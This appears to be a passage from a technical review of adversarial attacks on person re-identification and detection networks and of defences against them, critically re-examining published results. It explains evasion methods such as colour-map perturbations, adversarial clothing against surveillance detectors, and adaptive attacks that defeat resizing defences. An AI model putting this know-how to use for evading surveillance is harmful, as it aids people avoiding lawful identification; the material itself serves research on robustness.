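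A colour map can change the contrast within a greyscale network's input as well as its overall brightness. For example, if a red jacket and a green one have the same grey value, a map can raise every channel of the red by 8 and lower every channel of the green by 8, so that the jackets differ by 16 units in greyscale.

The CIFAR-10 attack was stronger than Yang and colleagues' because it could change each channel by about 25 units and computed a new colour map for each image. It also succeeded against an image classifier, which has less reason to depend on colour than a re-identification network does. So a successful colour-map attack does not by itself show that a network relies heavily on colour.

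An attack that changes only hue and saturation can still change luminance. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes an earlier attack of this type, which converts the image to hue, saturation and value (the largest of the red, green and blue channels) and shifts the first two. Changing the red (200, 40, 40) to the green (40, 200, 40), for example, keeps the value at 200 but raises the luminance from 88 to 134.

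The map can alter texture a little. Laidlaw and Feizi add a penalty that makes similar colours move in similar directions, but Yang and colleagues' formulas contain only the bound. Without the penalty, the map could raise one grid point by 8 and lower the next by 8. Two shades 10.6 units apart would then swap order, and a faint dark fold in a sleeve would become light. If the map instead lowered the darker shade and raised the lighter one, the difference would grow to 26.6 units. The map cannot add marks to a uniform surface, but real clothes have shading, which it can strengthen, weaken or invert.

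### A dataset in which people change clothes

If the colour map works because networks match people by clothing colour, it should be less effective against a network that has learned to cope with changes of clothes. In a related test, Yang and colleagues prepared their combined attack, with meta-learning, on Market-1501 or DukeMTMC-reID and used it against a model trained on DeepChange. They compared it with an earlier method that adds one fixed noise pattern.

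| Attack prepared on | Model attacked | No attack | Fixed noise | Colour map and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | IDE, MSMT17 | 42.3 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | IDE, MSMT17 | 42.3 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Market-1501 | DeepChange | 9.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | DeepChange | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The combined attack did clearly more damage than plain noise on MSMT17, but slightly less on DeepChange. Yang and colleagues think the main reason may be that nobody in the PersonX images changes clothes, so the attack did not learn from such cases.

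They trained a version of the attack with DeepChange in place of PersonX, but tested it only on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID. It was much weaker than the PersonX version, leaving an mAP of 13.7% instead of 2.4% when they moved from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC-reID. They did not test it on DeepChange, where their explanation predicts an improvement.

Less reliance on colour would explain the result equally well, because the colour half of the attack would then contribute little. Yang and colleagues give no DeepChange result for the colour map alone, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. The model's mAP was only 9.2% before the attack, which leaves little room for differences. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks on such models could target the face and the background instead of the clothes.

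### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on re-identification have mostly used noise or visible patches. Bian and colleagues' attribute attack trains noise to make each attribute, such as the upper clothes, resemble the least similar one in the batch. The noise can change any pixel value, so the attack does not isolate the effect of colour.

The attack is trained on several kinds of re-identification model by feeding ordinary images into the part of the network meant for infrared images, and infrared images into the part meant for ordinary ones. This is supposed to make the noise disturb features that both kinds of image share, not only clothing colour.

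Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a network that produces a patch for each image in a single pass. They tested the patches only by pasting them digitally into pedestrian images. The mAP of OSNet, which they trained against, fell from 90% to 0.4%, and that of a ResNet-50 they kept out of training fell from 72% to 0.4%. A patch of random content lowered these scores only to 75% and 68%, so covering part of the person explains only a small part of the drop.

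They also used an image generator to make patches that look natural. These worked almost as well on OSNet, leaving an mAP of 5%, but the unseen ResNet-50 kept an mAP of 43% and still ranked the right person first for 87% of queries. Shrinking the patch by a factor of three raised mAP to as much as 60%. The patches combine colour, contrast and texture without a small bound, so these results are weak evidence about colour alone.

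Lighting could shift colours over a whole figure, but the recent work on lighting attacks concerns faces. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a method that computes natural-looking light settings to make a face-recognition system fail. The method's developers tested it with real lighting equipment. No comparable attack on person re-identification seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

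### Printed clothing and re-identification

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) explains that most digital attacks on re-identification do not carry over to the physical world because the attacker does not control the digital images. Small colour shifts would probably also disappear among the ordinary differences between cameras. Laidlaw and Feizi thought large, uniform colour changes might survive better than fine noise, but did not test this on real objects.

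The digital attacks change only the query, but a printed shirt would appear in the gallery images too, because the person wears it in front of every camera. A shirt in an unusual colour would then become another cue linking the images.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this in *advPattern*, which they describe as the first physical attack on deep re-identification. They used a pattern that the network represents differently from different cameras. Their objective keeps images of the wearer from the same camera close together and pushes images from different cameras apart. Like the colour map, the pattern exploits differences between camera views, but it can use shapes and strong contrasts as well as colour.

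The researchers tested the patterns on five people, using three cameras and 14 positions between about 5 and 10 metres away. The test was white-box, and they also had images of each wearer from the camera positions. On average, the network ranked the right person first for 27.1% of queries. The figure was 4.2% when they pasted the patterns digitally into images not used to design them, so the attack lost much of its effect in the physical world.

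The results are rough, because accuracy at each position is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each wearer accounts for 20 points. It was 0% at four positions and 80% at another. Wang and colleagues compare the 27.1% with 87.9%, the network's accuracy on their whole dataset of 30 people. But their results by position imply that the network matched all five wearers correctly without the pattern, so the fall in this test was from 100%. They give the average fall as 62.2 points in the text, but the individual results average 74.3.

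In a second test, they designed patterns to make the wearer match a chosen person. This succeeded at rank-1 for 47.1% of queries on average, and again varied with position, from 0% to 80%. They left attacks on an unknown network for later work. These tests, with five wearers and two older networks, show that a printed pattern can disrupt re-identification, but not how reliably it would work against a system whose parameters the attacker does not have.

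### Printed clothing and person detectors

Most research on adversarial clothing concerns person detectors. If the detector misses someone, it crops no image for the re-identification network to match, so the network's reliance on colour plays no part in the failure.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) traces how adversarial patterns developed from a single printed patch to T-shirts, then to patterns covering whole garments and more natural-looking camouflage. Covering the garment matters because a patch on the chest works only when the camera can see it.

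In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), a printed shirt evaded detection outdoors 47% of the time, up from 17% for an earlier patch printed on the same style of shirt. The tests used video of people walking, so the shirt creased and its angle to the camera changed. With people and places not used to design the shirt, it succeeded 48% of the time against one detector and 59% against another.

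*AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% at most viewing angles for full camouflage clothing, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This suggests that the exact pattern matters, not just mottled colours. The 47% and 90% figures come from tests with different detectors and conditions, so they are not directly comparable. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found that one set of clothes could defeat several defences that had mostly been tested against smaller patches.

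*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration of a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. The label "PERSON" vanished from the screen when Koebler held the shirt in front of the camera and returned when he took it away. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras with object recognition at a Berlin underground station. The demonstration used one detector and a shirt held up to the camera, so it does not show how the shirt performs when someone wears it in a crowd.

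None of these tests measured re-identification. A pattern that hides the wearer from a detector in most frames could make matching easier in the remaining frames, because few other people would wear anything like it.

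## Whether training on altered colours makes a model robust

If relying on colour makes re-identification networks easy to attack, training them to rely on it less should make them harder to attack. Yunpeng Gong and various co-authors tested this by training networks on images with altered colours. These networks resisted attacks better, but most of the tests also resized each image before matching, so the effect of the resizing has to be separated from that of the training.

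### Greyscale patches and whole greyscale images

Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*, turn part of the training data grey. Each training image has a 5% chance of losing all its colour, or a 40% chance of losing it inside a rectangle of random size, shape and position. The identity label stays the same, so the network must learn to match a person in a red jacket with the same person when part of the jacket is grey. They chose the two probabilities by testing values from 1% to 100% and averaging the results of three training runs at each value.

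Gong, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Eliminate Deviation with Deviation for Data Augmentation*, explain why training on altered colours might help even without an attack. White and grey clothes look alike under some lighting, as do black and dark blue, or brown and yellow, so a network that has overfitted to exact shades may rank the wrong people first. They also give a mathematical argument that a group of networks that vote on the answer makes fewer errors when one of them has trained on greyscale images. The argument assumes that the greyscale training doesn't make the group's answer worse on any image, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

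The experiments are more convincing. On Market-1501, training with whole grey images raised the mAP of a simple baseline network from 71.6% to 73.5%, and training with grey rectangles raised it to 74.9%. Adding images in which DG-Net had swapped people's clothes, which takes far more computation, raised it only to 72.1%.

Neither paper tests the networks on greyscale images, so neither shows how much this training reduces their reliance on colour. The reduction could be small when only one training image in 20 is fully grey.

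### Mixing colour, grey and sketch channels

Gong, Zeng and colleagues also mixed channels from different versions of the same picture, including a greyscale image and a sketch, which shows mainly edges. In this scheme, about 10% of training images become fully grey, 5% have one or two colour channels replaced by the greyscale channel, and 5% have one or two replaced by the sketch.

A red jacket with RGB values (200, 40, 40) has a luminance of 88. Replacing the red channel with this grey value gives (88, 40, 40), a dark, dull red. Replacing green and blue gives (200, 88, 88), which is pinkish. The network therefore trains on the same jacket in several shades, with its seams and folds in the same places.

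They tested two attacks on a strong re-identification network trained on Market-1501. The noise had been prepared on other networks, AlignedReID for the mis-ranking attack and HACNN for the metric attack of Bai and colleagues. Before matching, the defence shrank each query to roughly 100 by 50 pixels and enlarged it again. The table gives rank-1 accuracy and mAP. The noise from the mis-ranking attack was strong enough for people to see.

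| Defence | Mis-ranking attack | Metric attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 / 0.6 | 56.7 / 62.6 |
| Resizing only | 63.5 / 63.0 | 68.4 / 72.4 |
| Greyscale training and resizing | 77.4 / 75.8 | 77.8 / 79.3 |
| Channel mixing and resizing | 90.9 / 89.2 | 87.2 / 86.1 |

Gong and colleagues report a rise in accuracy from 0.2% to 93.3%, but that figure is for a slightly weaker version of the mis-ranking attack. In their table, resizing alone accounts for about 63 points of the gain, and training on altered colours contributes up to 27 more. They did not test that training without resizing.

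Part of the robustness gained by training on altered colours may also come from the type of test, because noise prepared on an ordinary network may transfer poorly to one trained on different images. Testing this requires noise prepared with access to the defended network.

### The joint defence

Gong and colleagues ran such tests on the joint defence they proposed along with the local transformation attack. The defence has a training part and a resizing part. During training, each image has a 5% chance of turning grey, a 5% chance of channel mixing, and a 5% chance of some other change, such as inverting the image, altering its contrast or reducing the number of brightness levels. Each image also has a 10% chance of changing only within a random rectangle. Gong and colleagues added the rectangles because too much variety had made the network overfit.

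Before matching, the resizing part shrinks each image to 110 by 50 pixels, enlarges it to 220 by 100, shrinks it to 110 by 50 again, and enlarges it to the 256 by 128 that the network takes. Gong and colleagues reason that resizing removes fine noise but keeps outlines, so it should protect outlines while the training protects colour.

The ablation, an experiment that adds the parts one at a time, uses k-reciprocal re-ranking, a common extra step that reorders the ranked list by checking whether matches are mutual. A stranger in a plain white shirt may be close to the query but even closer to many other people in white shirts. The right person's image is more likely to have the query among its own nearest neighbours, and to share other neighbours with the query, so it moves up the list. Without an attack, re-ranking raised the undefended network's mAP from 72.2% to 84.7%.

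The table gives rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 with re-ranking, for attacks on the queries with ε = 5.

| Model | No attack | Iterative metric attack | Self metric attack | Local transformation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.2 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Channel mixing | 90.8 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| All training changes | 91.5 | 31.7 | 58.4 | 25.2 |
| All training changes and resizing | 91.0 | 61.3 | 85.6 | 66.2 |

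Channel mixing alone raised accuracy by only 2.9 points under the local transformation attack and 0.4 points under the self metric attack. If reliance on colour explained the vulnerability, the gain should have been larger, because channel mixing is the part of the training that most directly teaches a network to ignore shades of colour.

The full set of training changes helped far more against the self metric attack, where accuracy rose to 58.4%. However, the added changes affect much more than colour. Inverting an image swaps light and dark, and changing its contrast alters brightness everywhere, so the network may simply have learned to tolerate a wider range of inputs.

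The gains also do not fit the colour explanation. Gong and colleagues designed the local transformation attack to target colour, while the self metric attack starts from random noise, so training on altered colours should help most against the local transformation attack. It added 11 points there and nearly 41 points against the self metric attack. The local transformation attack is most likely stronger for other reasons, such as its use of a new reference at every step.

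Re-ranking also contributes to these figures. Under the local transformation attack, it raised the full defence's score from 56.5% to 66.2%, but the undefended network's only from 13.3% to 14.2%. An attacker who alters only the query leaves the relations between gallery images intact, and re-ranking can use them if the query's embedding is roughly correct.

### Resizing and training together

In the order in which Gong and colleagues added the parts in their ablation, altered colours helped little. Resizing, which has nothing to do with colour, raised accuracy under the local transformation attack by 41 points, almost four times the gain from all the training changes. They also tested resizing on the undefended network, which allows a fuller comparison.

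| Training | Without resizing | With resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 31.4 |
| All training changes | 25.2 | 66.2 |

Resizing alone added 17 points and the training alone 11, but together they added 52. So the large gain needs both.

Gong and colleagues could argue that they predicted this pattern, with the training protecting colour and the resizing protecting outlines, but two defences that each weaken the same noise could also produce it. Accuracy does not fall in a straight line as noise grows. When Yang and colleagues halved the perturbation in their combined attack from ε = 8, mAP rose by 7 points, and halving it again added 40. Two defences that each halve the effect of the noise would therefore look weak separately and strong together, even if neither specifically protected colour or outlines.

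The paper also reports two sets of scores for the full defence, on the same dataset and with the same scores for the undefended network. Under the local transformation attack, the defence scores 66.2% in the ablation and 73.5% in a comparison with other defences. The corresponding scores are 61.3% and 66.9% under the iterative metric attack, and 85.6% and 86.5% under the self metric attack. Gong and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from separate training runs.

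Two measurements of what should be the same defence differ by 7.3 points, which makes smaller effects, such as the 2.9-point gain from channel mixing, harder to interpret. The comparison with adversarial training is also affected. An adversarially trained network that used the same resizing scored 62.7% under the local transformation attack, so the joint defence is either 3.5 or 10.8 points better, depending on which measurement is used.

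### What resizing removes

Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels into fewer ones. If four neighbouring pixels carry noise of +5, −5, +5 and −5, averaging them in pairs cancels the noise. If all four carry +5, both averages are still +5. Shrinking therefore removes fine speckle but keeps a broad shift, such as a whole jacket turning slightly redder.

Gong and colleagues' tests of different sizes are consistent with this. Under the local transformation attack, the undefended network's rank-1 accuracy was 14.2% with no resizing and 15.9% when its input was resized once to 220 by 100 pixels, not far below the input size. Shrinking to 110 by 50 gave 25.5%. Then enlarging to 220 by 100 added almost nothing (25.8%), while a second shrink to 110 by 50 raised accuracy to 31.4%.

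Since shrinking the images helps, some of the damage from ordinary attacks must come from fine patterns. Resizing should barely affect an attack that works mainly by shifting the colour of whole garments, so it should give little protection against the colour map of Yang and colleagues, which moves every pixel of one colour by the same amount. Training on altered colours might help there, because it teaches the network to accept other shades, but Gong and colleagues did not test such an attack.

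The image size at which the attacker works probably matters as well. The attack here seems to have computed noise for the enlarged 256 by 128 image, so it could use finer detail than the stored 128 by 64 image contains. Shrinking to 110 by 50 leaves about one-sixth as many pixels as the enlarged image has, but two-thirds as many as the stored one, so it removes much of the noise while keeping most of the real detail. The defence might gain less against an attacker who had to alter the stored image, because that attacker could not use such fine noise.

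### How a defence can hide gradients

An iterative attack follows the gradient, the derivatives with respect to the pixel values. A defence can make these derivatives useless without making the network any harder to fool, which is called gradient masking.

Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 119 becomes 112. The derivative at 119 is zero, because a tiny change does not affect the rounded value, and the attack has no direction to follow. But raising the value by two units, to 121, changes the rounded value from 112 to 128. The weakness is still there, and in this case larger, but a standard attack cannot find it.

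In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of the nine hid their gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. For a step like rounding, the attack runs the defence normally but skips the rounding when it calculates derivatives. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still accurate enough to guide the attack.

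A convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs knowing exactly how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues consider it necessary for anyone proposing a defence to attempt such an attack.

### Randomised resizing of classifier inputs

One of the defences they broke closely resembles the resizing in the joint defence. Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed it for an image classifier that normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. The defence enlarges each image to a random size of up to 330 pixels on a side and places it at a random position on a black background of 331 by 331 pixels. The attacker knows the range of sizes but not which size the defence will pick for a given image.

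The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tested on their defence targeted a small set of fixed resizing patterns at once, and the classifier still gave the right answer for 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They judged an attack on a larger set of patterns to be computationally impossible.

Athalye and colleagues ran one by averaging the derivatives over random transformations. For a re-identification network, the same idea gives

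g = (1/k) · Σ ∂D(f(tᵢ(x′)), f(x)) / ∂x′

where t₁ to tₖ are k random resizings, f gives the embedding and D is the squared distance. The attack then moves each pixel value by α · sign(g) and draws new resizings for the next step. Suppose that the derivative for one pixel is +2, −1, +3 and +2 under four resizings. An attack that happened to draw only the second would lower the pixel value, but the average is +1.5, so the averaged attack raises it, which works for three of the four sizes.

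This attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% with a bound of about 8 units. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten tries, each with a new random size. The same averaging also defeated a defence that crops and rescales images at random.

Other tests of randomised defences support the same conclusion. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated three defences that randomly change a classifier's input, including one based on cropping and rescaling. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) notes that Xie and colleagues' evaluation did not include an attacker with full knowledge of the transformations, and that some later defences looked strong because the attacks on them used poor approximations of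 the gradient.

### Whether the joint defence would survive an adaptive attack

Gong and colleagues say, citing Xie and colleagues, that varying the sizes at random within a range would keep the defence effective even if an attacker knows about the resizing. They report no test of this, and Athalye and colleagues had already reduced Xie and colleagues' defence to 0.0%.

Their remark also implies that the attacks in their tables used noise computed for a 256 by 128 image, without accounting for the system shrinking it. If so, the resized results show how well the defence works against an attacker who does not know about the resizing, although Gong and colleagues describe the tests as white-box.

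The resizing in the joint defence is easier to attack than Xie and colleagues' version because it uses the same sizes every time. Each pixel of the resized image is a weighted average of original pixels, with known weights, so the attacker can include the resizing in the gradient calculation by the chain rule, with no randomness to average out. The attack would then favour noise that survives shrinking. Losing fine patterns would probably make the attack somewhat weaker, but a 110 by 50 image still has 16,500 pixel values to change.

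The tests of altered training alone are closer to adaptive, since the attacker prepared the noise on the defended network itself. The method's most trustworthy rank-1 figures are therefore those without resizing, which range from 25.2% under the local transformation attack to 58.4% under the self metric attack. Even these may be too high, since Gong and colleagues' self metric attack did less damage to an undefended network than Bouniot and colleagues' version at the same bound.

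Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is hiding gradients. One is that a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box attack, since an attacker who has the network should always do at least as well as one who does not. The joint defence does not show this sign. Without re-ranking, its rank-1 accuracy was 81.1% under the transferred mis-ranking attack and 47.1% under the white-box iterative metric attack. However, the two tests used different networks, and passing such checks is weak evidence that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as proof, although it does not catch every case.

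A good adaptive test would run the published attacks with derivatives calculated through the whole resizing sequence and many more than 15 steps. Repeating it with random sizes and averaged derivatives would test the claim about randomisation. Running both tests on a network trained only with grey patches and on another trained only with brightness changes would also show whether the protection comes from altered colours.

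### Later tests on re-identification networks

No one seems to have published an independent re-test of the joint defence. Zhou and colleagues cite it but leave it out of their comparison of defences, and they describe early heuristic defences in general as unreliable because of gradient masking.

Their comparison does include median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours and so, like shrinking, removes fine noise. Under the self metric attack at ε = 8, smoothing raised the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 0.27% to only 3.57%. Also reducing the number of brightness and colour levels raised it to 6.98%.

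Bian and colleagues tested the random resizing of Xie and colleagues on re-identification. They prepared several attacks on a network trained on DukeMTMC-reID and applied them at ε = 8 to a different network, trained on Market-1501. They tested that network with random resizing and with JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail. The table gives mAP, and the undefended scores come from another of their experiments on the same type of network.

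| Attack | Undefended | Random resizing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| Yang and colleagues' attack, noise only | 26.3 | 67.8 | 57.9 |
| Mis-ranking attack | 46.3 | 43.3 | 51.2 |
| MUAP, a fixed noise pattern | 42.9 | 48.5 | 57.4 |
| Bian and colleagues' attribute attack | 22.0 | 26.6 | 27.8 |

Random resizing worked very well against one attack but changed the scores under the other three by no more than six points, slightly lowering the score under the mis-ranking attack. None of these attackers knew the network's parameters or adapted to the defence. An earlier attack by the same group gave a similar result, cutting average mAP by 59.0% across these two defences and an adversarially trained network.

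The mis-ranking result appears to conflict with that of Gong, Zeng and colleagues, who found that resizing alone raised rank-1 accuracy under this attack from 0.2% to 63.5%. The type of resizing probably explains much of the difference. They shrank each image to about 100 by 50 pixels, whereas Xie and colleagues' method enlarges it slightly and so keeps most of the fine noise. The noise also came from different source networks, and it was visible to people in Gong, Zeng and colleagues' test.

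### Accuracy without an attack and on a new dataset

The joint defence makes the model perform worse on unattacked images. The table gives rank-1 accuracy and mAP without re-ranking, first on the dataset used for training and then on one the network had not seen.

| Trained on | Tested on | Undefended | Joint defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 88.4 / 72.2 | 88.7 / 70.3 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | DukeMTMC-reID | 78.7 / 62.3 | 77.2 / 57.8 |
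| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC-reID | 36.1 / 18.9 | 42.5 / 21.5 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | Market-1501 | 45.7 / 19.6 | 47.5 / 19.4 |

The largest loss is 4.5 points of mAP on DukeMTMC-reID. Re-ranking reduces this loss to 2.3 points and turns a 1.9-point loss on Market-1501 into a 0.3-point gain. Grey patches probably did not cause the loss, since they raised a stronger network's mAP on DukeMTMC-reID from 76.4% to 77.3%. The more drastic training changes or the resizing may be the cause. Resizing alone lowered the undefended network's mAP by only 0.4 points on Market-1501, but Gong and colleagues did not repeat that test on DukeMTMC-reID.

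On the unseen dataset, the defence clearly helped only the network trained on Market-1501, which gained 6.4 points of rank-1 accuracy on DukeMTMC-reID. Nearly all of that gain came from the random rectangles, since it was 0.8 points without them. (In their text, Gong and colleagues report gains of 3.1 points without the rectangles and a further 4.8 with them, which does not match their table.) The network trained on DukeMTMC-reID gained 1.8 points of rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 and lost 0.2 points of mAP.

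Turning 5% of the training images grey gave more consistent gains on unseen data. In tests by Gong, Zeng and colleagues, it raised a stronger network's rank-1 accuracy from 45.5% to 48.2% when the network was trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, and from 58.2% to 65.0% the other way round. These results used re-ranking but not the common practice of blanking out random rectangles in training. New cameras record clothes in slightly different shades, and a network that has sometimes trained without colour seems to cope better with this. Adversarial attacks are a harder test because the attacker searches for the changes that the network handles worst.

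## Other defences and what each costs

Training on altered colours relies on a guess about what attackers exploit. Adversarial training avoids this guess by training the network to correctly match images produced by attacks on it. It has the best results in direct comparisons against strong attacks, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by half on some datasets. Other approaches clean the image before matching, separate colour from identity inside the network, or add cues such as how a person walks.

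### Adversarial training for embeddings

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ; θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the training images. For each batch, the attack searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Because this changes the network slightly, the attack has to start again for the next batch.

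For re-identification, the inner step of adversarial training uses a metric attack, while the outer step can still use the ordinary identity and triplet losses. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021), attacks on a synthetic dataset moved the embeddings of an adversarially trained network much less than those of an ordinary one.

Bai and colleagues generated adversarial versions of the training images in advance and added them to the training set. This takes little compute, but the network is never trained on attacks that target the weaknesses it develops later. Bouniot and colleagues instead generated new attacks throughout training, which is now the standard method.

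### The Furthest-Negative Attack

Bouniot and colleagues also devised the Furthest-Negative Attack. Their self metric attack gives an embedding no destination, but this one uses other images as guides. It finds the person whose images lie farthest from the attacked one and then increases

L(x′) = Σ D(x′, p) − Σ D(x′, n)

Each p is another image of the same person, each n is an image of the farthest person, and D is the distance between embeddings. The attack takes small signed steps within the bound, like the other metric attacks.

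Suppose a query image lies 0.3 and 0.5 from two images of the same person, and 1.6 and 1.8 from two images of the farthest person. Then L = 0.8 − 3.4 = −2.6. If the attack moves the query's embedding so that the distances become 1.5 and 1.6 to the same person and 0.4 and 0.5 to the farthest person, L rises to 3.1 − 0.9 = 2.2. The query is now close to images of the person it least resembled, and the correct matches are near the bottom of the ranked list.

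### Results on Market-1501

Zhou and colleagues compared defences under three attacks at ε = 8, each with 16 steps. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. Bit-depth reduction stores each colour channel with fewer levels to erase small changes. DAS (Wei, Pan and colleagues, 2024) varies the strength of the attacks during training.

| Defence | No attack: rank-1 / mAP | Furthest-Negative Attack: rank-1 | Self metric attack: rank-1 | Iterative metric attack: rank-1 |
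|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 / 78.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 91.5 / 77.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Median smoothing | 92.0 / 78.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Bit-depth reduction and median smoothing | 90.1 / 77.2 | 2.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| Attacked images made in advance | 91.0 / 76.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 88.2 / 69.7 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.7 |
| DAS | 88.4 / 69.8 | 24.9 | 49.1 | 39.8 |
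| Zhou and colleagues' method | 88.2 / 68.5 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 62.0 |

The defences that barely affect ordinary accuracy give the network little protection. Combining bit-depth reduction and median smoothing works little better than using either alone. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) cites earlier work that similarly found an ensemble of weak defences is not enough.

The network trained on attacked images made in advance is hardly more robust than an undefended one, so the attacks used in training apparently have to be updated as the network changes.

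### Where the gain comes from

Zhou and colleagues' new ideas account for only 2.9 points of the rise in rank-1 accuracy from 18.1% to 55.2% in their comparison. They copied the lower figure, a result for standard adversarial training, from the DAS paper. Their own baseline, adversarial training with the Furthest-Negative Attack and none of their additions, reached 52.3%. The other 34 points therefore come from the difference between two versions of standard adversarial training.

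Zhou and colleagues do not explain that difference. Image size, training schedule and the strength of the training attacks could all contribute. Their test attack may also have been weaker than the one in the DAS paper. It reduced the scores of undefended networks to almost zero on other datasets, but an attack that does this can still miss the remaining weaknesses of a defended network.

They tested each of their four additions separately, and the gains below are in rank-1 accuracy under the Furthest-Negative Attack on Market-1501:

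- **Varied perturbations (2.2 points).** Training multiplies each finished perturbation by a random factor between 0.3 and 1.05, so the network sees weak and strong versions. It also moves 1% of the identity label to the person the attack was aiming for.
- **A discriminator (1.5 points).** A small second network tries to tell from an embedding whether the image was under attack, and the main network learns to make this impossible.
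- **Balanced data (1.1 points).** The training set includes the diffusion model's extra images.
- **Meta-learning (0.6 points).** Each batch splits three to one. Training makes a trial update on the larger part and checks that it also helps on the smaller part.

Changing the batch size mattered more than any of these. With 32 images per batch instead of 64, the plain baseline reached 55.9%, slightly above the full method's 55.2% at 64. With 256, the baseline fell to 44.6%. The full method beat the baseline by 1.0 to 4.2 points at every batch size. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so differences of a point or two are hard to trust.

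None of the additions targets colour. The generated images may show people's clothes in the shades of other cameras, but they are meant to balance the data. Nearly all the protection comes from training on unrestricted pixel noise, so its success does not show whether colour was part of the weakness. Zhou and colleagues did not report testing the defended network on greyscale images, which would show whether it relies less on colour than an ordinary one.

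### What adversarial training costs

The drop in accuracy on ordinary images depends heavily on the dataset. The table gives rank-1 accuracy and mAP for a ResNet-50 with and without the full method of Zhou and colleagues. The attack is the Furthest-Negative Attack at ε = 8.

| Dataset | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
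| Market-1501 | 92.0 / 78.5 | 88.2 / 68.5 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 55.2 / 32.0 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 83.8 / 68.8 | 75.8 / 55.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 43.5 / 26.0 |
| MSMT17 | 76.6 / 48.1 | 49.8 / 23.4 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 26.7 / 10.6 |
| CUHK03 | 44.4 / 43.0 | 21.6 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 4.0 / 6.1 |

On Market-1501, the defence lowers mAP by ten points but rank-1 accuracy by fewer than four. An operator who looks only at the top match would hardly notice, but one who wants every sighting of a person would miss more of them. On MSMT17, whose 15 cameras and varied lighting are closer to a real installation, the defended network loses more than half its mAP. The Market-1501 results therefore understate the loss of accuracy.

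A larger network did not prevent the drop in performance. A ResNet-101 lost 16 points of mAP on Market-1501, and its rank-1 accuracy under attack, 54.9%, was no better than the ResNet-50's.

Protection also weakens on new cameras. A defended network trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID had a rank-1 accuracy of 34.7% without an attack, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary network, but its accuracy fell to 12.9% under attack. When the datasets were swapped, the defence lowered accuracy without an attack from 53.5% to 50.1%, and the defended network's accuracy under attack was 21.9%.

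Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training because every step of the inner attack needs its own pass through the network, but it does not slow down searching afterwards. On Market-1501, one round through the training images took 21 seconds for ordinary training, 329 for the plain adversarial baseline and 546 for the full method. Over the 120 rounds that Zhou and colleagues used, that is about 41 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours on one graphics card.

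*RobusTReID* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a transformer separate paths for clean and attacked images during training. The paper reports better resistance to several types of attack, with no obvious drop in accuracy on clean images.

### How far to trust the results under attack

The white-box results on the defended networks are fairly consistent with adversarial training. The defence adds no resizing or rounding that could hide the gradient, so an attacker can calculate derivatives directly through the network. Attacks that Zhou and colleagues prepared on other, ordinary networks did far less damage than the white-box attacks, as expected without gradient masking. Under a transferred Furthest-Negative Attack, the defended ResNet-50 still ranked the right person first for 84.3% to 87.2% of queries.

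However, all three test attacks take similar signed steps, and the network had trained on one of them. Sixteen steps is also few for a defended model. A stricter test would use hundreds of steps, several random starting points and a different kind of optimiser. 55.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the true figure.

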